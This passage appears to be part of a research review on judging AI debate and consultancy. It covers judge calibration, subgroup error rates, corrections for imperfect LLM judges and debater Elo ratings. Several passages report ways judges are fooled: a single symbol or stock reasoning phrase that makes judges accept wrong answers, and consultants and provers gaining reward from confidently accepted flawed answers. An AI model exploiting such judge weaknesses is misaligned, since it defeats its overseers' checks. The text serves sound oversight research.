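Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the true answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge with 95% confidence lost 0.07 points when right and 4.3 when wrong. Judges averaged roughly −0.8 in human debates and −1.05 in human consultancies, again before the penalty. If they had given the same verdicts but always reported 84% confidence in debates and 74% in consultancies, they would have averaged about −0.63 and −0.83. In consultancies, they did slightly worse than someone who always reported 50%, which scores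 −1. A small number of very confident mistakes could account for much of the loss.

Khan and colleagues only let judges give probabilities between 5% and 95%. The judges were underconfident in debates, where their Brier scores were better than in consultancies. The limit may partly explain why they were not overconfident at the top of the scale, though the judges and debaters were also different.

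Khan and colleagues also compared judges' Brier scores separately for consultants who defended the right answer and those who defended the wrong one. The scores varied about as little between judges as in debates when the consultant defended the right answer, but much more when the consultant defended the wrong one. Some judges were therefore much worse than others at knowing when a consultant might have fooled them. Neither team drew separate calibration curves for different kinds of true answer in debates.

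### Discarding doubtful verdicts

If confidence is informative, discarding doubtful verdicts should raise accuracy on the rest, called selective accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested this with static debates, in which judges read a finished transcript. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of questions and were 94% accurate, compared with 88% for all verdicts. The discarded verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time. The filter removed about two thirds of the errors, but it also discarded more than three right verdicts for each wrong one. At every threshold, accuracy was higher in debates than in consultancies.

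Filtering raised accuracy by more, but from a much lower starting point, when judges faced factual questions about little-known scientific developments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those rated at least 75, and 75.0% for those rated at least 85, so raising the threshold from 75 to 85 hardly helped. Verdicts rated at least 85 made up 27.6% of the total. In consultancies, confidence rose although accuracy did not. Because 0 on this scale meant "not at all confident", a rating of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right, and the ratings cannot be used directly in the ECE formula.

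Selective accuracy can also rise while the error rate gets worse on either correct or flawed solutions. Suppose the earlier verifier, which judged 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions, usually has high confidence when it accepts a solution and low confidence when it rejects one.

| | All verdicts | Confident verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 92 | 88 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 8 | 1 |
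| Flawed solutions accepted | 38 | 30 |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 62 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| Wrong-rejection rate | 8% | 1% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 38% | 46% |

Accuracy rises by three points, but the share of flawed solutions accepted rises by eight, because the filter keeps 79% of the wrong acceptances and only 56% of the right rejections. In general, filtering lowers the wrong-acceptance rate only if it removes a larger share of wrong acceptances than of right rejections. Similarly, it lowers the wrong-rejection rate only if it removes a larger share of wrong rejections than of right acceptances.

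Whether the filter helps in training depends on what developers do with the discarded cases. If they leave these cases out, Youden's J on the remaining cases falls slightly, from 0.54 to 0.53. If they keep the cases but give them no reward, the verifier rewards 88% of all correct solutions and 30% of all flawed ones, so J rises from 0.54 to 0.58. Sending the cases to a more reliable judge would help more, but it would not correct the 30 confident wrong acceptances.

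Confident errors confined to one side are the worst case because they defeat this safeguard. If those 30 acceptances were the verifier's most confident verdicts, raising the threshold would discard correct verdicts and keep all 30 errors. Weighting votes by confidence, which helped the human panels of Khan and colleagues, would give these errors more influence. The verifier could make these errors and still be well calibrated overall if it were underconfident on other verdicts in the same confidence band.

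Confident errors can also do more damage in training. If the reward is the judge's probability that a solution is correct, a flawed solution accepted with 55% confidence earns 0.55, and one accepted with 99% confidence earns 0.99. A prover therefore gains more by finding flawed solutions that the judge accepts confidently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that wrong acceptances are more harmful than wrong rejections, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward. But in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, both error rates affect the direction of learning equally. A judge that confidently rejects one kind of true answer could train a model to stop giving it.

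### Model judges' confidence

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on the transcripts their human judges had seen. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B as its next output. Unlike the human judges, it was overconfident in all formats. In consultancies, its accuracy was not high even on its most confident verdicts.

The judge's confidence was usually lower when swapping the answers changed its verdict. But Khan and colleagues report that in "25% of the total cases" it stayed more than 98% confident while reversing its verdict. They do not make clear whether the total is all the cases they tested or only those in which the verdict changed. Either way, one of the two opposite verdicts in each of these cases was wrong, so the judge was right exactly half the time despite being almost certain.

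Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) later found the same tendency in many newer models. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they asked 14 models to compare 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct response and one subtly wrong one. The table gives results for seven of the models when the researchers asked for a verdict and a confidence rating together.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
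|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The more accurate judges were generally better calibrated. But an accuracy of 20% on a two-way choice is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring may have counted other outcomes, such as ties, as errors. That would exaggerate the overconfidence of the weaker models.

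Tian and colleagues also measured confidence from output probabilities and from how often the model gave the same verdict in ten attempts. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.45 with output probabilities and 0.47 with repeated attempts, so it remained overconfident by both measures. Repeated attempts measure only how stable a verdict is, so a judge that made the same mistake ten times would count as 100% confident.

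Some 2026 models report their confidence much better, at least when they answer questions themselves. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles and questions about exact words in well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Nobody was trying to persuade these models of a wrong answer, so the results are only weak evidence about their confidence as judges of a debate.

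Afrin and Shihab asked models to estimate the probability that another model's answer was correct. Their eight main judges, all small open models, had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%.

Developers can try to correct such probabilities with a formula fitted to answers whose correctness they know. One method, temperature scaling, moves all probabilities towards or away from 50%. Another, Platt scaling, can also shift them all in one direction. Of the two, only Platt scaling could correct the one-sided verifier that always reported 80% confidence. It would raise the reported probability that a solution is correct from 0.8 to 0.95 for accepted solutions and from 0.2 to 0.35 for rejected ones. The verdicts would stay the same, since 0.35 still means rejection.

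A correction that works on one task may fail on another. In the tests by Afrin and Shihab, Platt scaling fitted on a different task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task.

A judge's confidence can also predict its errors on most of a test but not on one part of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes an automatic judge, Jev Choice, that rated chatbot replies on several qualities. When it rated how engaging the replies were, it got 83.1% of 59 pairs wrong with an average confidence of 0.72, and its error rate was about the same at every level of confidence it used. On the other qualities, its error rate fell steeply as its confidence rose. A confidence threshold chosen from those other ratings would have let through many of its mistakes about engagement.

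## Breaking results down by question type and prior belief

A judge's error rates on true and false claims can look equal over a whole test but differ within every part of it. Suppose a judge checks 200 mathematical claims and 200 factual ones, half of each true, and tends to believe the mathematical claims and doubt the factual ones.

| Claims | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Gap |
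|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | +20 points |
| Factual | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | −20 points |
| All | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 |

Within each subject, the judge's errors depend strongly on which answer is true, but this dependence disappears in the totals. Based on the totals, someone using this judge only for mathematics would expect it to accept 20% of false claims, but it would accept 30%.

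Breaking the results down by subject also shows how to improve the judge. Its criterion (the c of signal detection theory) is −0.38 for mathematics, where it is too lenient, and +0.38 for facts, where it is too strict. These values cancel in the totals, where c is zero and the judge's threshold for acceptance appears to need no change. Setting the threshold separately for each subject so that c is zero in both would lower the overall error rate from 20% to about 18%. Shifting both thresholds in the same direction would reduce errors in one subject and increase them in the other.

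Pooling subjects can also create a gap that exists in neither subject if the true and false claims are not matched by subject. For example, a judge might err on 10% of mathematical claims and 30% of factual ones, whether or not the claims are true. If 150 of the 200 true claims are mathematical and 150 of the 200 false ones are factual, the judge will reject 15% of true claims and accept 25% of false ones.

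### Choosing groups and testing for an interaction

As with the split, experimenters should choose the groups in advance, using features that the verdicts cannot affect. These include the subject of a claim, whether the judge can see the source, and what the judge believed beforehand. The judge's confidence after a debate is a poor choice because the debate changes it.

They then test for an interaction, which means that the gap between the two error rates differs from group to group. The simplest measure subtracts one gap from the other. In the example this gives

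(30 − 10) − (10 − 30) = 40 points,

with a standard error of

√[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.077,

so the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 55 points. With the same 400 claims, the average gap has a standard error half as large. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average gap therefore takes about four times as many claims.

Testing each group separately doesn't show whether the gap differs between groups. If the gap is 12 ± 10 points in one group and 8 ± 10 in another, only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 4 ± 14 points and could easily be zero.

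Researchers often use logistic regression instead, which models the logarithm of the odds of an error and can allow for differences between judges. The two methods can give different results. Suppose false claims raise a judge's error rate from 5% to 10% in one subject and from 30% to 47.5% in another. The gaps are 5 and 17.5 percentage points, but false claims multiply the odds of an error by about 2.1 in both subjects, so the regression shows no interaction. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale in advance too.

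Every extra group or split adds another chance of a false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first passes, because 0.01 is below 0.0125 but 0.02 is above 0.0167.

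### Debate with and without a hidden text

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate helped on some types of task but not others. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same text. The ninth used questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. The table compares judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone.

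| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate clearly helped on some of the nine tasks and helped little or not at all on others, and an average over all of them would have obscured this difference. When judges lacked the article, debate helped most of them, but reading the article themselves helped every judge more. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, only GPT-3.5 benefited, and that benefit would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction for the nine comparisons in the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the debater, so when it judged, the debaters were no more capable than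 it was.

The question types differ in what the judge can see, but also in what the judge may already know. A hidden Wikipedia article may contain facts the judge knows, while a hidden short story probably doesn't. One pair of tasks used by Kenton and colleagues avoids this problem. Both tasks use the GPQA science questions, but in one the debaters also have an expert's explanation of the answer, so the subject matter stays the same while the debaters' knowledge changes.

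Splitting a single task by the correct answer would have shown little. If each answer were true for half of the task's 128 questions, there would be 64 on each side. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval for each side is

±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 64) ≈ ±10 points,

and the interval for the gap between them is about ±14 points. A real gap would have to be about 20 points wide for the test to detect it four times out of five. Splitting every task for every judge would also produce 33 gaps, of which one or two would look significant by chance even if all the judges erred evenly.

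### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Experimenters can also group verdicts by what the judge believed at the start. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both formats and could cite sources, some of them unreliable.

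| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. During the debates, both groups gained about 7 points. The reported improvements differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

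Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics (p = 0.2). This does not show that debate helped one group more than the other. Rahman and colleagues tested the interaction directly and found that it was not significant (p = 0.13).

Their counts also make it possible to split consultancy verdicts by whether the consultant was right.

| Judges | Accuracy when the consultant was right | Accuracy when the consultant was wrong |
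|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 47% |

Sceptics believed truthful consultants nearly as often as mainstream judges did, but were misled much less often by wrong ones. The 18-point difference when consultants were wrong has a 95% interval of about 6 to 30 points, which is somewhat too narrow because each person judged several claims. Debate may have had less room to help sceptics because they already resisted false advice better.

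Debate also improved the judges' Brier score, from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by always reporting 50% confidence.

Some of debate's advantage may come from who the judges were. The consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised as a group. Judges in both formats were similarly accurate before the arguments, but that mainly measures what they knew, not how well they weighed arguments.

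### People with a true or a false belief

Whether judges held mainstream or sceptical views hardly affected how many claims they got right at the start. Carro and colleagues chose beliefs with a much stronger effect. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first said whether a development existed, then chose which of two more specific statements about it was true. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, is likely to reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

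| Format | Belief | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 38% | 34% |

Across both belief groups, accuracy in debates rose significantly from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028 after Holm's correction), though the rises within each group were not significant. Debate appears to have helped people with false beliefs most, but part of their rise may be a return to a more typical level. They started at 20% accuracy, compared with 30% to 38% for people with false beliefs in the study's four other conditions.

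In two of those conditions, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people. Accuracy rose from 65% before the debate to 70% after it for people with true beliefs, and from 28% to 44% for those with false ones.

| Belief | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| True | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
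| False | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups. People with false beliefs gained more because they had more wrong answers to correct. If anything, they were easier to talk out of right answers, though these figures come from only 25 people.

It is unclear whether debate's advantage over consultancy depends on prior belief. In the single-judge conditions, final accuracy was 12 points higher with debate than with consultancy for people whose prior beliefs were true, and 10 points higher for people whose prior beliefs were false. The difference between these advantages is 2 points, with a 95% interval of about ±29 points, so the data are compatible with debate's advantage being much larger for either group. Carro and colleagues planned for at least 20 people in each group, which is enough to detect only a large difference in yes-or-no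 verdicts.

### Model judges given a belief

Researchers can assign a prior belief to a model judge. Carro and colleagues put a general belief in each model's instructions and had the model judge the same debates with a true version of the belief and with a false one.

| Judge | True belief: accuracy before → after | False belief: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
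| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% → 74% | 45% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% → 70% | 25% → 33% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77% → 62% | 11% → 18% |

Debate partly corrected the false belief in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but pushed GPT-5.2 and Qwen further into error. Claude Sonnet 4 also moved further into error, though its change was small enough to be chance. Averaging over the two beliefs hides these changes, as the totals did in the example with mathematical and factual claims. GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose by one point, from 51.5% to 52.5%, because an 11-point loss with a false belief nearly cancelled a 13-point gain with a true one.

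Llama's and Gemma's accuracy moved towards 50% whether their prior belief was true or false. Much of this is explained by a preference for the first argument, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. When Gemma's prior belief was true, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% if the argument for the right answer came first and fell to 29% if it came second. Qwen also preferred the first argument, but when its prior belief was false, its accuracy fell in both orders, so argument order cannot explain the whole decline.

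Consultancy also moved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy towards 50%, lowering it from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. The consultant argued for each answer half the time, so a judge that sometimes deferred to it would lose accuracy if it started out mostly right and gain accuracy if it started out mostly wrong.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of model judges, the judges' confidence depended more on the belief they were assigned than on whether they were right. After controlling for both factors, they found that confidence after a debate was about 10 points higher for answers that fitted the belief, but only 3.5 points higher for correct answers. Correct answers usually had higher confidence than incorrect ones when the belief was true, but lower confidence when it was false. Discarding low-confidence verdicts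 when the belief was false would therefore have removed mostly correct ones.

Models assigned these beliefs are a weak guide to how people who hold them would respond. The models were partly playing a role, since without the assigned beliefs the five larger ones chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. Their instructions told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction more closely than the second. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, its verdicts on debates matched those of the people it imitated only about two thirds of the time.

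### Believing that the AI is usually right

A judge may also start out expecting the AI system to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5 and knew that it was usually, but not always, right. GPT-3.5's own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

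Participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the model answered correctly and 38% of those it got wrong. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy (73% with the arguments, 69% without). But it raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right.

Recchia and colleagues found this benefit in an exploratory analysis. The interaction test they had planned checked whether the arguments made people more selective about when to move towards the model's answer, and it found no significant effect (p = 0.48). People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, so some of the benefit may come from trusting the model less rather than from spotting its mistakes.

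In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions written by the model, but these did not improve accuracy. Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

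Recchia and colleagues interpret the increase as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have failed on questions where most online material is misleading, and someone who had never seen its answer might have reached the same wrong conclusion. Ten people did the research without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. Their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help decide between the two explanations, although ten people would give only a rough estimate.

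### Separating belief from truth

The human results of Carro and colleagues have a different problem. The technology described is real in all ten topics, so a true belief always means accepting that it exists and a false belief means doubting it. Debate might have moved people towards the truth or just towards believing in new technology. A debater who says that a technology exists can offer real or invented names and dates, while a debater who denies it has less to describe.

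The middle column of the table below gives the combined results for the 324 people. The right-hand column shows what would happen if debates moved people towards belief by the same amounts when the development did not exist.

| | Development exists | Development does not exist (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| People who believe in it | 65% → 70% | 35% → 30% |
| People who doubt it | 28% → 44% | 72% → 56% |

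A judge affected in this way would become more accurate on every topic in the study and less accurate on every topic in the right-hand column. The experiment included no topics of that kind, so its results cannot rule out this effect. Randomly assigning beliefs to models does not solve the problem, because the true belief they were assigned was also always that the development exists.

Experimenters can fix this by including topics where the doubters are right, so that each belief is true about half the time. They can then compare error rates on true and false claims separately for believers and doubters. Rahman and colleagues came closer to this balance, because their claims did not simply follow from either outlook. But this also made it harder to predict from a judge's general views whether they expected a particular claim to be true. If experimenters ask judges about each claim before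 the arguments begin, as both teams did, they can group verdicts by that expectation instead.

Random assignment can control for differences in difficulty. In an experiment like the one by Recchia and colleagues, researchers could flip a coin to decide which of the two answers to label as the AI's. The label would then be wrong as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The researchers would have to mislead participants about how reliable the label was, and explain this afterwards.

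All of these designs need large samples. Two beliefs and two possible truths make four groups of verdicts. If accuracy is about 70%, each group needs about 165 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the believers' gap and the doubters' gap, and about 660 for a 10-point difference.

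## Applying measured error rates to new questions and stronger debaters

In real use, a judge faces questions with no answer key, and often arguments from a newer and stronger model. We can still estimate how many answers are right from the judge's verdicts and its error rates on a labelled test, provided those rates have not changed.

### Correcting a result without an answer key

Suppose the example verifier, which accepts 92% of correct solutions and 38% of incorrect ones, checks a new batch and accepts 70% of it. Let θ be the unknown share of correct solutions. The verifier's acceptances come from both kinds:

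0.70 = 0.92 × θ + 0.38 × (1 − θ) = 0.38 + 0.54 × θ.

Solving for θ gives (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.59, so about 59% of the batch is correct. The general version is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.54.

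If the verifier's specificity has meanwhile fallen from 62% to 45%, the same 70% acceptance rate means that only about 41% of the solutions are correct: (0.70 + 0.45 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.41. The new verdicts alone don't show whether specificity has fallen, so they can't establish which estimate is right.

The uncorrected acceptance rate equals the true share of correct solutions only when that share is about 83%. It overestimates smaller shares and underestimates larger ones. With the original error rates, the verifier should accept between 38% of a batch (if every solution is wrong) and 92% (if every solution is right). An acceptance rate of 30% would give a corrected estimate of −15%, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues set such estimates to zero, but in a large batch an impossible value is also a sign that the error rates have changed.

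### How precise the corrected figure is

The correction adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of it:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ J.

Here p is the share accepted among n new solutions, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions used to measure them. With 1,000 new solutions and the original 100 of each kind, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 49% to 70%. Checking more unlabelled solutions would narrow the interval only a little, to about 9 points either side even with an unlimited number.

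In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, Lee and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

Dividing by J magnifies sampling error when the judge is weak, so it may be better to ignore the judge and use the human labels on the new batch directly. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct labelling, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

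Prediction-powered inference uses labels from the new batch more efficiently. People label a random sample of the batch, measure how far the judge's acceptance rate in that sample exceeds the true share of correct solutions, and subtract the excess from the acceptance rate on the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The paper's variance formulas give the following results for the example if people label 200 solutions from the new batch and the verifier checks another 1,000.

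| Method | 95% interval around 59% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points |

The Rogan–Gladen formula's one advantage is that it can reuse old labels when the share of correct solutions has changed. In the original test, 50% of the solutions were correct and the verifier accepted 65%, an excess of 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the new batch's 70% acceptance rate would give an estimate of 55% correct. The formula gives 59% because it accounts for how the excess changes with the share of correct solutions. However, it assumes that the verifier's error rates on correct and on incorrect solutions are the same in the new batch as in the original test.

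### Reusing one calibration sample for several models

That assumption often fails when the solutions come from a different model. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve half of their problems, but the new model's mistakes are more convincing, so the verifier's specificity is 62% for the old model and 45% for the new one. The verifier accepts 65% of the old model's solutions and 73.5% of the new model's. Correcting both figures with the old model's error rates gives 50% and 66%. The correction increases the false improvement from 8.5 points to 16 because it divides the difference by 0.54.

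Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this reversed the result of a comparison. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were as follows.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
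|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration sample for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval excluded the true value. Using labels from another model doesn't fix this, because Fiedler shows that an unbiased version of PPI++ with shared labels is the Rogan–Gladen formula again.

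Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a calibration sample, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the confidence intervals for both gaps excluded a tie.

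J can also stay the same while the judge's leaning reverses. If the verifier wrongly rejected 38% of a second model's correct solutions and wrongly accepted 8% of its incorrect ones, J would still be 0.54. But the verifier would accept only 35% of a batch that was half correct, and correcting that figure with the original error rates would give an estimate below zero for the share of correct solutions. Experimenters therefore need to compare both error rates, not just J.

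### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

As in these examples, specificity falls when the same judge checks work by stronger models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each problem and solver, they chose four correct and four incorrect solutions where possible. As the solver became stronger, verifiers rejected far fewer of its wrong solutions and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. By contrast, as problems became harder, verifiers recognised fewer of the correct solutions, but the number of wrong ones they caught did not change consistently.

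Overall accuracy could hide this decline, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose the verifier's specificity falls from 62% to 45% while the share of correct solutions rises from 50% to 90%. Its accuracy then rises from 77% to 87%, even though it accepts 55% of wrong solutions instead of 38%.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test in which models check each step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, found a similar pattern. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than mistakes by the other two. The rate of wrong rejections also varied with which model wrote the solution. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's.

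The solvers in these studies were not trying to deceive anyone, and attacks aimed at a judge can change its error rates much more. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which a single symbol or a stock phrase that usually introduces reasoning was enough to make a judge accept an answer. The average wrong-acceptance rate rose to 81% for Llama-3-70B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1.

### Separate ratings for the true and the false side

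In debate, both sides become more persuasive at once, and accuracy depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^[(rating 2 − rating 1) ÷ 400]).

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to winning 64% of debates. Calculating a debater's overall rating requires no answer key. Khan and colleagues then used the key to give each debater two more ratings, one for debates where it defended the correct answer and one for debates where it defended the incorrect one. The advantage of arguing for the truth is the first of these ratings minus the second.

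When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends on the debater's advantage, which is its rating on the true side minus its rating on the false side. A debater rated 1,100 on the true side and 900 on the false side has an advantage of 200 points, so the expected accuracy is 76%. If both ratings rise by 150 points, the debater is more persuasive but expected accuracy stays at 76%. If the true-side rating rises by 150 points and the false-side rating by only 50, the advantage grows to 300 points and expected accuracy rises to 85%.

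Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, which they built from four language models by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts or having the model revise its arguments after criticism. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the true answer instead of the false one. Their debates also led to more accurate verdicts on a separate set of 400 questions.

Consultancy showed the opposite pattern. As the consultant chose from more drafts, its persuasiveness increased more when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for true answers and so had more room to improve at defending false ones.

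Consultants arguing for the true answer may also have had little room to raise their win rate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, notes that Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. An agreement rate of 90% and an accuracy of 54% imply that consultants won about 94% of the time when they were right and 86% when they were wrong. Greater persuasiveness could therefore add at most 6 points to the first figure but 14 to the second.

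Kenton and colleagues used the same ratings with five debaters on a wider range of tasks. All five did better when arguing for the truth, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their overall ratings. It may have grown slightly on questions about an article hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, there was no clear trend, and the judge was about equally accurate with weak and strong debaters. The debates had only opening arguments, so they did not test whether stronger debaters are better at rebuttal.

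Like accuracy, this advantage is an average, so experimenters should also calculate it separately for each kind of true answer.

### Training debaters and consultants to win

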